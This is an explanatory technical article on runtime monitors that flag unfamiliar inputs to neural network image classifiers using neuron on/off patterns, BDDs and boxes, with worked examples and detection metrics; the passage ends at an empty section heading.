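# Neural network monitors based on neuron activation patterns and abstractions

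## What does an activation monitor check, and why add one?

An activation monitor runs beside a trained neural network and warns when the values inside the network fall outside those recorded on the training data. Researchers designed these monitors for perception systems in which a wrong answer can hurt people, such as a camera system that locates the car ahead or the runway below. The monitor can attach a warning to an answer, but it doesn't change the answer.

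### Layers, neurons and feature vectors

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, which consist of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

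The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. An activation monitor reads one of them, called the watched layer, though some designs read several. For each input, the values of the neurons in the watched layer form a list of numbers called the feature vector. A watched layer with 40 neurons gives a feature vector of 40 numbers, whatever the size of the input image.

The method depends on the assumption that layers close to the output hold high-level information, and that their values are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) state this assumption in *Outside the Box*. It is plausible for the classes in the training data, since training pushes the network to separate them. But training does not push the network to separate these classes from ones missing from the training data, so the feature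 vector of an unfamiliar object may land anywhere, including among those of a familiar class.

### A forced choice, and a misleading percentage

A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. It has no output for "none of these", so a network trained on digits will return a digit even for a photograph of a shoe.

Most classifiers also attach a percentage to the answer, but a low percentage does not reliably mark an unfamiliar input. The percentage comes from the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each raw output by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. The percentages always add up to 100 over the known classes, leaving no share for an unknown class. The exponential also exaggerates differences between raw outputs, so outputs of 5, 2 and 1 give the first class about 94 percent.

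In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91 percent. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) fed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, which classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of 95 percent or more.

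*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor drives a ReLU network's confidence in some class towards 100 percent. The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so for images the evidence has to come from experiments. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still treats overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data as a problem that existing training methods handle badly.

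However, Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on correctly classified ones, so comparing the confidence on two inputs can help even when either value alone is misleading.

The other reason to add a monitor is that a network in service has no correct answers to compare its output against. A car's camera system, for example, has no label confirming that the object ahead really was a pedestrian. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan list indirect substitutes. Engineers can compare the output with a second sensor, check it against physical laws, or look for objects that vanish from one video frame to the next. Those checks work for any perception software, whereas an activation monitor uses the hidden values behind the output, which only a neural network has.

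### From training data to a warning

To build the monitor, the engineer freezes the trained network, runs the training data through it again, and records each input's feature vector at the watched layer. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, and Henzinger and colleagues keep only the inputs that the network classifies correctly. Henzinger and colleagues add that this choice is not crucial for detecting new classes, but that it reduced the number of novelties the monitor missed in their experiments.

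The engineer sorts the recorded feature vectors by class and replaces each collection with an abstraction, a simple set that contains all the recorded vectors and usually many others. This is necessary because a new photograph of a familiar object almost never reproduces a recorded vector exactly, so a monitor that required an exact match would warn for almost every input. One common kind of abstraction uses on/off patterns, which reduce a feature vector to one bit per neuron, 1 if the value exceeds a threshold (usually zero) and 0 otherwise. The monitor then stores the set of patterns that occurred, typically in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. The other common kind is the box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound taken from the recorded values.

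At runtime, the network computes the feature vector at the watched layer while classifying the new input as usual. The monitor looks up the abstraction for the *predicted* class and warns if the feature vector lies outside the accepted region. In an example from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but the scooter produces an on/off pattern that no car in the training data produced. Because the lookup depends on the prediction, a feature vector typical of trucks triggers a warning if the network predicts "car", unless the accepted region for cars also contains that vector.

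The test is fast. Henzinger and colleagues measured less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, using boxes on several layers. The designer of the surrounding system decides what happens after a warning. For example, a car may fall back on another sensor, or a doctor may look at the scan. Frequent warnings can also be a sign to developers that conditions have drifted away from the training data and that the network needs an update.

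### What a warning proves, and what silence does not

The engineer builds an abstraction for each class that contains every feature vector recorded for that class. The monitor warns when an input's feature vector lies outside the abstraction for the predicted class. A recorded training input therefore never triggers a warning, and every warning means that the network produced a vector or pattern absent from the record for that class.

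Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call this a "sure guarantee", in contrast to the probabilistic statements of ordinary machine-learning detectors. They argue that it makes such a monitor easier to certify, because real traffic will probably differ from any test set and make those probabilities unreliable. The guarantee is modest, however. It only concerns whether a pattern is in the record, and an ordinary image that the network classifies correctly can produce a pattern that isn't there. The record also leaves out training images that the network misclassified, so these may well set off the monitor.

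An input that the monitor accepts may still be unlike the training inputs. In a small example from Henzinger and colleagues, the monitor watches a layer of two neurons, and five training inputs of one class give the feature vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). The tightest box around them runs from 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the other. A monitor using this box would accept the vector at its corner, (0.04, 0.39), although no training input combined those two values. This problem grows with the number of neurons, because a box checks each neuron separately and ignores which values occurred together. Even an exact match with a recorded feature vector would not prove that the two *inputs* were alike, because a network can map very different images to the same hidden values.

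Henzinger and colleagues state a stronger result for an abstraction that has "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. A warning from a monitor using such an abstraction proves that the input does not belong to the predicted class. But a finite training set cannot establish convergence, so the result describes an ideal case.

### Novel, wrong, or out of distribution

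People want monitors to catch different things, and they use the terms for these inconsistently. A novel input comes from a class or condition absent from the training data, such as a scooter when the training data contained no scooters. A misclassification is a wrong prediction on an input from a known class, such as labeling a sloppy 4 as a 9.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means detecting inputs that are unlike the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel. Researchers disagree about which inputs count as OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count only inputs from new classes, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical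 Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also count changes in weather, lighting or sensor noise as OOD.

Dario and colleagues also distinguish OOD from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to operate. For their runway detector, these conditions include clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft within a specified approach cone. Training data can fall outside the ODD, and only 7,868 of their 12,212 training images, about 64 percent, lay within the cone. Whether an input is OOD or outside the ODD also doesn't determine whether the network gets it wrong, since networks handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on some familiar ones.

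Dario and colleagues refuse to call box monitors OOD detectors because a warning based on hidden values cannot show whether the input was strange or the network misread a normal one. They classify these monitors as detectors of model errors. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as OOD detectors. If a monitor warns about a foggy runway that the network located correctly, the warning counts as a success when scored as OOD detection but as a false alarm when scored as error detection.

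### Counting the mistakes

A false alarm is a warning on an input that the monitor should have accepted, and a miss is the absence of a warning on an input that should have raised one. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with counts from a digit experiment by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, converted here to 10,000 images. The monitor was meant to detect misclassifications, and it accepted only on/off patterns that had occurred in training.

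| | Monitor warns | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Input should raise a warning | Detection: 82 | Miss: 37 |
| Input should be accepted | False alarm: 684 | Correct silence: 9,197 |

Precision is the share of warnings that were right, here 82 of 766, or 10.7 percent. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of targets that the monitor caught, here 82 of 119, or 69 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that triggered a warning, here 684 of 9,881, or 6.9 percent. This monitor caught most of the errors, but about nine in ten of its warnings were for digits the network had classified correctly.

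Precision depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Suppose one input in a thousand is novel, and a monitor detects 95 percent of novel inputs and falsely flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it detects 95 of the 100 novel ones and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings are correct.

Some detectors output a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold for a warning. Researchers compare these detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn target, meaning an input the detector should flag, gets a higher warning score than a randomly drawn acceptable input. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100 percent. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, using low softmax confidence as the warning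 sign gave an AUROC of 90 percent. The noise images averaged 91 percent confidence, but the detector could still separate them from real digits because the digits usually had even higher confidence.

A second common figure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 percent, but papers differ on which class they count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, which makes FPR95 the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts known inputs as positive. Its headline improvement from 34.7 to 4.3 percent is therefore a drop in the share of unfamiliar images the detector misses when it accepts 95 percent of known ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats unfamiliar inputs as positive but fixes the 95 percent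 on the known ones. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

### Four image collections

Most early experiments used the same small, public image sets:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.
- Fashion-MNIST: pictures of clothing, with the same number of classes and images as MNIST.
- GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark): 43 kinds of road sign, with 39,209 training and 12,630 test images.
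- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

None of these datasets contains novel inputs by itself, so experimenters have to create them. Henzinger and colleagues train a network on some of the classes and test it on all of them. Others take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset, as with the clothing images given to the digit classifier. That pairing is an easy test, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan cite their own use of it as an example of how not to collect test data.

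### Where the idea came from

Activation monitors grew out of formal verification, which tries to prove properties of programs mathematically. In 2018 Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, of the German research institute fortiss and the car-parts maker Denso, proposed recording which neurons were on or off. They tried the method on networks that recognise digits and road signs, and on a system that picks out the car in front on a motorway.

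Two papers then introduced boxes, independently according to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019, published at a conference in 2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues needed bounds on hidden values for a safety proof about an Audi steering network, and a monitor to check those bounds on the road. They noted that the monitor was useful even without the proof, since an unusually high or low value can point to gaps in the training data. Later in 2019, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling drew on program analysis to build box monitors aimed at detecting new classes. Boxes are still used, for example in the runway study by Dario and colleagues, which places one behind the detector, after separate checks on the aircraft's position and on the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.

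## How does a monitor of on/off neuron patterns work?

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka designed the on/off pattern for ReLU layers. They interpret a positive value as the presence of some high-level feature in the image, and a zero as its absence. A layer of five neurons with the values (0, 2.3, 0.1, 0, 7.8) has the pattern 01101.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, gives lower memory use as the reason for reducing values to bits. The bits for forty neurons take up 5 bytes, compared with 160 bytes for 32-bit numbers. A set of patterns also preserves which neurons were on together, which a box does not.

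The method is useful only if a trained network uses a small part of the patterns available to it. Forty neurons allow 2⁴⁰ patterns, about 1.1 trillion. If familiar inputs were spread evenly over all of these, almost every new input would produce an unseen pattern, and the warnings would be useless. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical result that ReLU networks use far fewer patterns than they could.

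### The comfort zone

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call the accepted region for a class its "comfort zone". It contains the patterns of the correctly classified training inputs of that class, plus all patterns within a Hamming distance γ of them. They define it one step at a time. Write Z(γ) for the zone of class c, and H for the Hamming distance:

- Z(0) = the patterns of all training inputs that have the label c and that the network classifies as c.
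- Z(γ) = Z(γ − 1), together with every pattern p for which some p′ in Z(γ − 1) has H(p, p′) = 1.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and training produced the single pattern 001. Then Z(0) is {001}. Flipping each bit in turn gives 101, 011 and 000, so Z(1) has four members. Z(2) also contains 111, 100 and 010, so only 110 would trigger a warning.

In a larger layer, the zone covers a much smaller share of the possible patterns. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored pattern adds at most 821 patterns to the zone: itself, 40 that differ in one bit, and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 that differ in two. It adds fewer when its neighbours overlap with those of another stored pattern. With about 6,000 MNIST training images per digit, the zone for one digit holds at most about 4.9 million patterns, less than 0.0005 percent of the 1.1 trillion possible patterns.

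A pattern chosen at random would therefore almost certainly set off the monitor. But the patterns a network produces aren't random, so the percentage doesn't measure how well the monitor detects novel inputs.

The count also changes quickly with the number of neurons. For a stop-sign monitor, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tracked only 21 neurons and tried values of γ up to 3. At γ = 3, each stored pattern covers up to 1,562 of about 2.1 million possible patterns, so a thousand well-separated stored patterns could cover roughly three quarters of them.

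Hamming distance counts every neuron's flip equally. A drop from 0.01 to 0 flips one bit, just as a drop from 50 to 0 does, though the first may be noise and the second may mean that a feature has vanished. The comfort zone includes neighbouring patterns, so it allows a few flips of either kind.

### Building the monitor

The engineer picks a watched layer and a value of γ, and the program then does the following:

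1. Create an empty set for each class.
2. Run each training input through the network. If the prediction matches the label, compute the pattern at the watched layer and add it to the set for that class.
3. For each class, take the current set and collect all patterns that differ from a member in at most one bit.
4. Repeat step 3 on the enlarged set until it has run γ times.

A plain list of patterns would be enough for steps 1 and 2, but step 3 can turn a few thousand patterns into millions. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka therefore store the sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a data structure that engineers had long used to check hardware designs.

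### How a BDD stores a set

A BDD is a graph of yes/no tests. Each node tests one bit and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1, and each exit leads to another node or to a final answer. Every path tests the bits in the same order. The set {000, 001, 011, 101} from the example above needs four nodes:

| Node | Tests | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first bit | go to B | go to C |
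| B | second bit | accept | go to D |
| C | second bit | go to D | reject |
| D | third bit | reject | accept |

To look up 011, the program starts at A, goes to B, then to D, and accepts. A full tree of tests for three bits would need seven nodes, but the BDD needs fewer. It accepts immediately after 00, because the third bit no longer matters. The paths that begin with 01 and 10 share node D, because the same endings are acceptable after both.

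A lookup tests each bit at most once, so with 40 neurons it takes at most 40 tests, no matter how many patterns the set holds. This is why Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka describe query time as linear in the number of neurons. A larger γ therefore doesn't raise the worst-case limit.

### Adding the neighbours

BDD software can perform step 3 on the whole set at once through an operation called existential quantification. Quantifying over bit j makes that bit irrelevant to membership, so the new set contains every pattern that was in the old set or would have been if bit j were flipped.

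In the earlier example of {001}, a dash can mark a bit that may have either value. Quantifying over the first bit gives −01, which stands for 001 and 101. Quantifying over the second gives 0−1, which stands for 001 and 011. Quantifying over the third gives 00−, which stands for 000 and 001. The union is {001, 101, 011, 000}, which is Z(1).

The same operations work on a set of thousands of patterns, and the program never has to go through them one by one. For 40 neurons, one round takes 40 quantifications and 40 unions per class. Freeing a bit removes its test from the graph, so the graph for −01 is smaller than the one for 001, although it represents more patterns. But unions can make the graph grow again.

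### Where BDDs run out of memory

Lookup time depends on the length of one path through the graph, but memory depends on the total number of nodes, which can grow exponentially with the number of bits. The same set can need a small graph or a huge one, depending on the order in which the graph tests the bits. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that finding the best order is NP-complete. Programs therefore rely on rules of thumb to choose one.

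Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit for a BDD at around 200 variables, or 200 neurons at one bit each. Their own monitors were much smaller. The digit monitor watched a layer of 40 neurons. The road-sign monitor covered only the stop sign and watched the quarter of an 84-neuron layer with the most influence on the output. The figure of 200 is therefore a rule of thumb about BDDs that their experiments did not test on neuron patterns.

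Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on every neuron in a layer. With 40 neurons, it took 48 seconds to build the monitor from 60,000 digit images and 17 seconds to check 10,000 new ones. Their own box monitor took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check the images, even though it covered four layers instead of one. With 84 neurons, a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory ran out while building the on/off monitor.

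The raw data is too small to have caused this failure, since the patterns of all the road-sign training images, at 84 bits each, take up only about 0.4 megabytes. The graph and the intermediate results of building it must have used up the memory. One failed run doesn't establish a general limit, because a different bit order or a better library might have worked, but it does show that we can't safely assume a monitor can handle 200 neurons.

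Once the BDD exists, the program checks a new input by following a single path through it, because the input already fixes every bit. Henzinger and colleagues also describe this lookup as a satisfiability problem, which takes a lot of computation to decide. That is true of Boolean formulas in general, where a program has to search for values that make the formula true, but the lookup needs no such search. The remaining difficulty is building and storing the BDD.

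More recent work on a related monitor is consistent with this. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, use BDDs to store a model's past inputs, rounded to intervals, and to find earlier inputs that resemble a new one but received a different answer. On a physics dataset of 10.5 million entries with 12 or 24 dimensions, the BDD version was the fastest with few dimensions and coarse intervals. On image data, it became the slowest of the methods they compared as the number of dimensions grew. Their monitor does not use hidden neurons, so these results are evidence only about BDDs.

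### Two bits per neuron

An on/off pattern treats values of 0.1 and 50 as the same, even if no training input pushed that neuron beyond 8. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) records each neuron's value more precisely by using two bits instead of one. Three thresholds c₁ < c₂ < c₃, which can differ between neurons, divide the possible values into four intervals, and the monitor stores the code of the interval each value falls in.

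With suitable thresholds this scheme reproduces both of the simpler monitors:

| Code | General rule for a value v | On/off monitor: c₁ = −∞, c₃ = ∞ | Min-max monitor: c₁ = −∞, c₂ and c₃ = lowest and highest recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | v > c₃ | never occurs | above the recorded range |
| 10 | c₂ ≤ v ≤ c₃ | on | within the recorded range |
| 01 | c₁ < v < c₂ | off | below the recorded range |
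| 00 | v ≤ c₁ | never occurs | never occurs |

In the min-max case, every training input produces the code 10 for every neuron, so the stored set has only one member. Any other code triggers a warning, so the monitor behaves exactly like a box. In the on/off case, c₂ has to be slightly above zero for a ReLU layer, because an off neuron has the value zero and a value equal to c₂ gets the code 10.

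With two bits per neuron, 40 neurons need 80 BDD variables, and a limit of 200 variables allows only 100 neurons. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan add that the Hamming distance loses its physical meaning. The codes 01 and 10 stand for neighbouring intervals but differ in two bits, whereas 00 and 10 differ in one bit although a whole interval lies between them. Enlarging the set to include patterns one bit away would therefore admit some large changes in a neuron's value and exclude some small ones.

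### Replacing the BDD with a list

In a 2023 paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Olber and colleagues consider the BDD method impossible to scale to modern networks. They instead store the patterns as a plain array of bits. A graphics processor (GPU) compares a new input's pattern with all stored ones in parallel, using XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and counting the ones. The smallest count is the Hamming distance to the nearest stored pattern, and the monitor warns if this exceeds a threshold τ.

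For the same bits and stored patterns, this test accepts exactly the same inputs as a comfort zone with γ = τ. A BDD stores all the neighbours in advance, which makes lookup fast, whereas the array stores only the recorded patterns and has to go through them on every lookup. But the array's memory grows only in proportion to the number of patterns and their length, so 60,000 patterns of 512 bits take up less than 4 megabytes. The engineer can also change τ without rebuilding anything, and the distance provides a graded score as well as a yes or no.

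The formula in the paper uses the nearest pattern among all training images. In their conference slides, Olber and colleagues instead store patterns separately for each layer and class, and compare a new image only with the patterns of its predicted class, as in the 2018 design. They also suggest a ball tree, a search structure that avoids comparing against every pattern, but the experiments in the paper did not use one. On a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, processing took 8 milliseconds per image for the VGG-16 network and 15 for ResNet-50, compared with 2 and 7 for thresholding the softmax probability.

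Dropping the BDD makes longer patterns practical, so the monitor can also cover the convolutional layers that make up most of an image network. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, and the outputs of one filter form a grid called a channel. A layer with 512 channels of 28 × 28 positions would give a pattern of 401,408 bits. Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to its average or maximum, which leaves 512 numbers. They recommend the maximum, which did better in their experiments.

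They then set the smallest p percent of the pooled values to 0 and the remaining positive values to 1. With five channels, pooled values of (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 5.0, 1.4) and p = 60, the pattern is 01010. A threshold of zero would be of little use because a channel with hundreds of positions is likely to have a positive value somewhere, so most bits would be 1.

As a result, a bit records whether a channel was among the strongest in its layer for that image, instead of whether a feature was present. Doubling all the values leaves the pattern unchanged, so the monitor cannot detect that an image activates the whole layer unusually weakly or strongly if the ranking of the channels stays the same.

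Olber and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for keeping only bits. When a ReLU neuron is off for some input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so the input does not change those weights in training. They conclude that binary patterns may be enough to represent familiar inputs. The gradient result is correct, but it only shows which weights an input changes, not whether the size of a positive value carries useful information. It also does not cover the percentile rule, which sets many active channels to 0. The case for binary patterns therefore rests on the experiments, in which they performed slightly to clearly better on average than the other detectors.

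### Settings that need unfamiliar examples

The 2018 construction needs only data from known classes, whereas Olber and colleagues also use a validation set of unfamiliar images to choose their settings. For each layer, they search for the percentile p, the type of pooling and the threshold τ that best separate these images from the familiar ones. They keep the k layers with the highest accuracy, trying k = 3, 5, 7 and 9. They then combine the layers' results either by majority vote or by adding up the amounts by which each layer's distance exceeds its threshold, after scaling.

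The best settings depend on which unfamiliar images the engineer uses for tuning. In the *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023), Olber and colleagues examined one layer of a VGG-16 network trained on clothing images. With p = 30, the monitor separated clothing from handwritten digits with 83 percent accuracy and from random noise with 67 percent. With p = 90, the figures were 64 percent for digits and 79 percent for noise. An engineer who tuned the monitor on noise would therefore have picked the worse setting for digits. To expose this problem, in their main evaluation they test each configuration on a third dataset not used for tuning.

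The basic guarantee still holds after these changes if the monitor stores patterns by class. A correctly classified training image never triggers a warning, because its distance to its own stored pattern is zero in every layer.

### What later versions kept

*Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up for object detectors, which draw a frame around each object they find. Its monitor stores one pattern for every correctly detected training object, taken from the last few layers, which classify the objects and need no pooling over the image. Here the plain threshold of zero worked best. In the layer with the best results, raising the percentile from 0 to 90 lowered the AUROC from 77.1 to 75.0 percent. Using the average distance to all stored patterns of the class instead of the smallest distance raised the AUROC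 in that layer only to 77.3 percent, and it loses the guarantee, because a training object can be far from the average of its class.

Yahiaoui and colleagues (2026) use on/off patterns only as a first step. They group training inputs of the same class whose patterns have a small Hamming distance, then fit a box around the actual neuron values of each group. For convolutional layers, they replace the on/off bit with the fraction of positions at which a channel is active, so a channel that is positive at 196 of 784 positions gets the value 0.25. They compare these fractions by summing their absolute differences, which equals the Hamming distance when every value is zero or one.

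## How are boxes and other shapes fitted around neuron values?

Unlike an on/off pattern, a box reflects how strongly each neuron was active. It also works with any activation function, because it needs no threshold between "on" and "off".

### Building the boxes

Henzinger and colleagues build the boxes for a watched layer in three steps:

1. For each class, run the training inputs through the network and collect the feature vectors of those it classifies correctly.
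2. Divide the vectors of each class into clusters, which are groups of vectors that lie close together.
3. For each cluster, record the smallest and the largest value of every neuron.

At runtime, the monitor accepts an input if any of the predicted class's boxes contains its feature vector. The accepted region for a class is therefore the union of its boxes.

The clustering uses the k-means algorithm, which places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Since k must be chosen in advance, Henzinger and colleagues keep raising it until the relative improvement in the sum of squared distances falls below a threshold τ. A smaller τ gives more and smaller boxes.

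Building a box from m vectors of d neurons takes O(dm) operations. Checking a new vector against one box takes O(d), with at most two comparisons per neuron. A box consists of 2d numbers, however many vectors it encloses. With 40 neurons and three boxes for each of ten classes, the monitor stores 2,400 numbers, while the 60,000 feature vectors from the MNIST training images contain 2.4 million. A new training vector can only move a bound outwards, so the program can update a box without keeping the old data.

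Clustering is the slowest step in building the box monitor. On MNIST it took Henzinger and colleagues 159 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds for creating the boxes. They leave out the clustering time when they compare those 8 seconds with 48 seconds for the on/off monitor. With clustering included, the box monitor took longer to build, although it covered four layers instead of one and was still much faster at runtime. Their conference slides call clustering the current bottleneck and suggest replacing it with an online version, which would process the vectors one at a time.

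### A worked example with two neurons

The small network from Henzinger and colleagues has two inputs x₁ and x₂, two watched neurons n₁ and n₂, and one output for each of two classes, here called A and B:

- n₁ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂)
- output A = 0.1n₁ + 0.8n₂ and output B = 1.1n₁ + 0.2n₂

The five training inputs of class A are the ones from earlier, whose feature vectors gave the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. The four training inputs of class B have the feature vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), which give the box [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. Each class has only one cluster here.

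The table follows three new inputs through the network. The first two come from the slides, and the third follows from the same weights.

| Input | Feature vector | Output A | Output B | Prediction | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.50, 0.51) | 0.458 | 0.652 | B | accepts, vector in box B |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (0.20, 0.24) | 0.212 | 0.268 | B | warns, vector in neither box |
| (19/30, 16/30) | (0.30, 0.51) | 0.438 | 0.432 | A | warns, vector in box B but not in box A |

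The third feature vector is at a corner of box B, but the network predicts A by a narrow margin. The monitor checks only the box for A, whose range for the first neuron ends at 0.04, so it raises a warning.

This kind of warning is rare in the example because the network predicts A exactly when n₁ < 0.6n₂, and only about 0.2 percent of box B satisfies that condition. Most of the monitor's warnings are for vectors like the second one, which lie outside both boxes.

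### Why the vectors are clustered first

A class can occupy several separate regions of the feature space, for instance because people write the digit 7 with and without a crossbar. A single box around the class then also covers the empty space between those regions.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) shows how clustering can reduce the area that boxes cover, using five points: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). One box around all five has an area of 0.72. If the first three points form one cluster and the last two another, their boxes have areas of 0.05 and 0.04, which add up to an eighth of the single box's area.

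Clustering the points can help more than fitting a tighter shape. The smallest convex region around the same five points, the shape a rubber band would take around them, has an area of 0.31. This is less than half the area of the single box but more than three times the combined area of the two small boxes. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so no single convex region can cover two clusters and leave out the gap between them.

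A drawback of small clusters is that their boxes can have zero width for some neurons, which Wu and colleagues observed often. In a ReLU layer this happens, for example, when a neuron is off for every vector in the cluster. Its interval is then [0, 0], so any positive value, however small, puts the vector outside the box. Engineers can counter this by adding a margin to the bounds.

### Balls, octagons, zonotopes and hulls

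Shapes other than boxes can also enclose a cluster. The table compares five shapes for a layer of 40 neurons. The last column gives the smallest area each shape can have around the five class A vectors from the worked example, as a percentage of the box's area.

| Shape | What the monitor stores | Numbers for 40 neurons | Checking a new vector | Area in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | a centre and a radius | 41 | O(d) | 236% |
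| Box | lowest and highest value of each neuron | 80 | O(d) | 100% |
| Octagon | the box, plus lowest and highest sum and difference of each pair of neurons | 3,200 | O(d²) | 74% |
| Zonotope | a centre and p direction vectors | 40 × (p + 1) | linear program in general | 100% |
| Convex hull | the outermost recorded vectors | 40 per stored vector | linear program | 50% |

A ball has the same radius in every direction, but neurons have different ranges. If one neuron varies between 0 and 1 and another between 0 and 50, a ball wide enough for the second barely restricts the first. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that balls are too coarse to be effective. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, likewise found ordinary Euclidean distance unsuitable for networks whose neurons have different scales.

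An octagon adds diagonal constraints to the box. These exclude the empty corner (0.04, 0.39) of box A, because its two values add up to 0.43, while the largest sum in the training data is 0.39. But the number of bounds grows with the square of the number of neurons.

A zonotope is the set of all points c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₚgₚ, where c is the centre, the g's are direction vectors and each ε can take any value from −1 to 1. If each direction vector is parallel to a coordinate axis, the zonotope is a box. Tilted direction vectors let a zonotope follow a diagonal cloud of points much more closely than a box can. However, a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The outermost points of class A form a triangle, and the smallest convex shape with this symmetry that contains a triangle has twice the triangle's area. No zonotope around the points in this example therefore has a smaller area than the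 box.

The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the recorded vectors, so it is the most precise convex shape available. A new vector v lies in the hull of v₁, …, vₘ if there are nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λₘ that add up to 1 and satisfy λ₁v₁ + … + λₘvₘ = v. Finding such weights is a linear program, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Standard software can solve it, but the monitor would have to do so for every new input and keep the outermost vectors in memory.

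### Boxes against octagons on MNIST

Henzinger and colleagues compared boxes with octagons on MNIST. The boxes detected more novel digits, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds compared with 121 for the octagons. But the boxes covered four layers with 283 neurons, while the octagons covered only the last hidden layer, with 40. The experiment compared two complete monitors, and the difference in detection doesn't come from the shape.

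An octagon around a cluster always lies inside the box around the same cluster, so on the same layer it triggers at least as many warnings as the box. If both monitors used the same clusters, boxes on the last hidden layer alone could not have detected more novel digits than the octagons did, so the additional detections must have come from the other layers.

The false alarms are more informative. Boxes raised fewer of them on four layers than octagons did on one. An input has to pass the check in every layer, so adding layers can only add false alarms. With the same clusters, octagons must therefore have raised more false alarms than boxes on the same layer.

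A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a cluster contains 2,000 vectors, and a new vector comes from the same source. The probability that the new vector exceeds the recorded maximum of any one quantity, such as a neuron's value or the sum of two values, is at most 1 in 2,001. The same limit applies to falling below the minimum. The new vector therefore violates on average at most 0.04 of a box's 80 bounds, but up to 1.6 of an octagon's 3,200. Violations tend to occur together, so many vectors would still violate none, but the octagon has far more opportunities for a false alarm. A more precise shape therefore needs more data before it accepts ordinary inputs reliably.

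### Few tests of zonotopes and hulls

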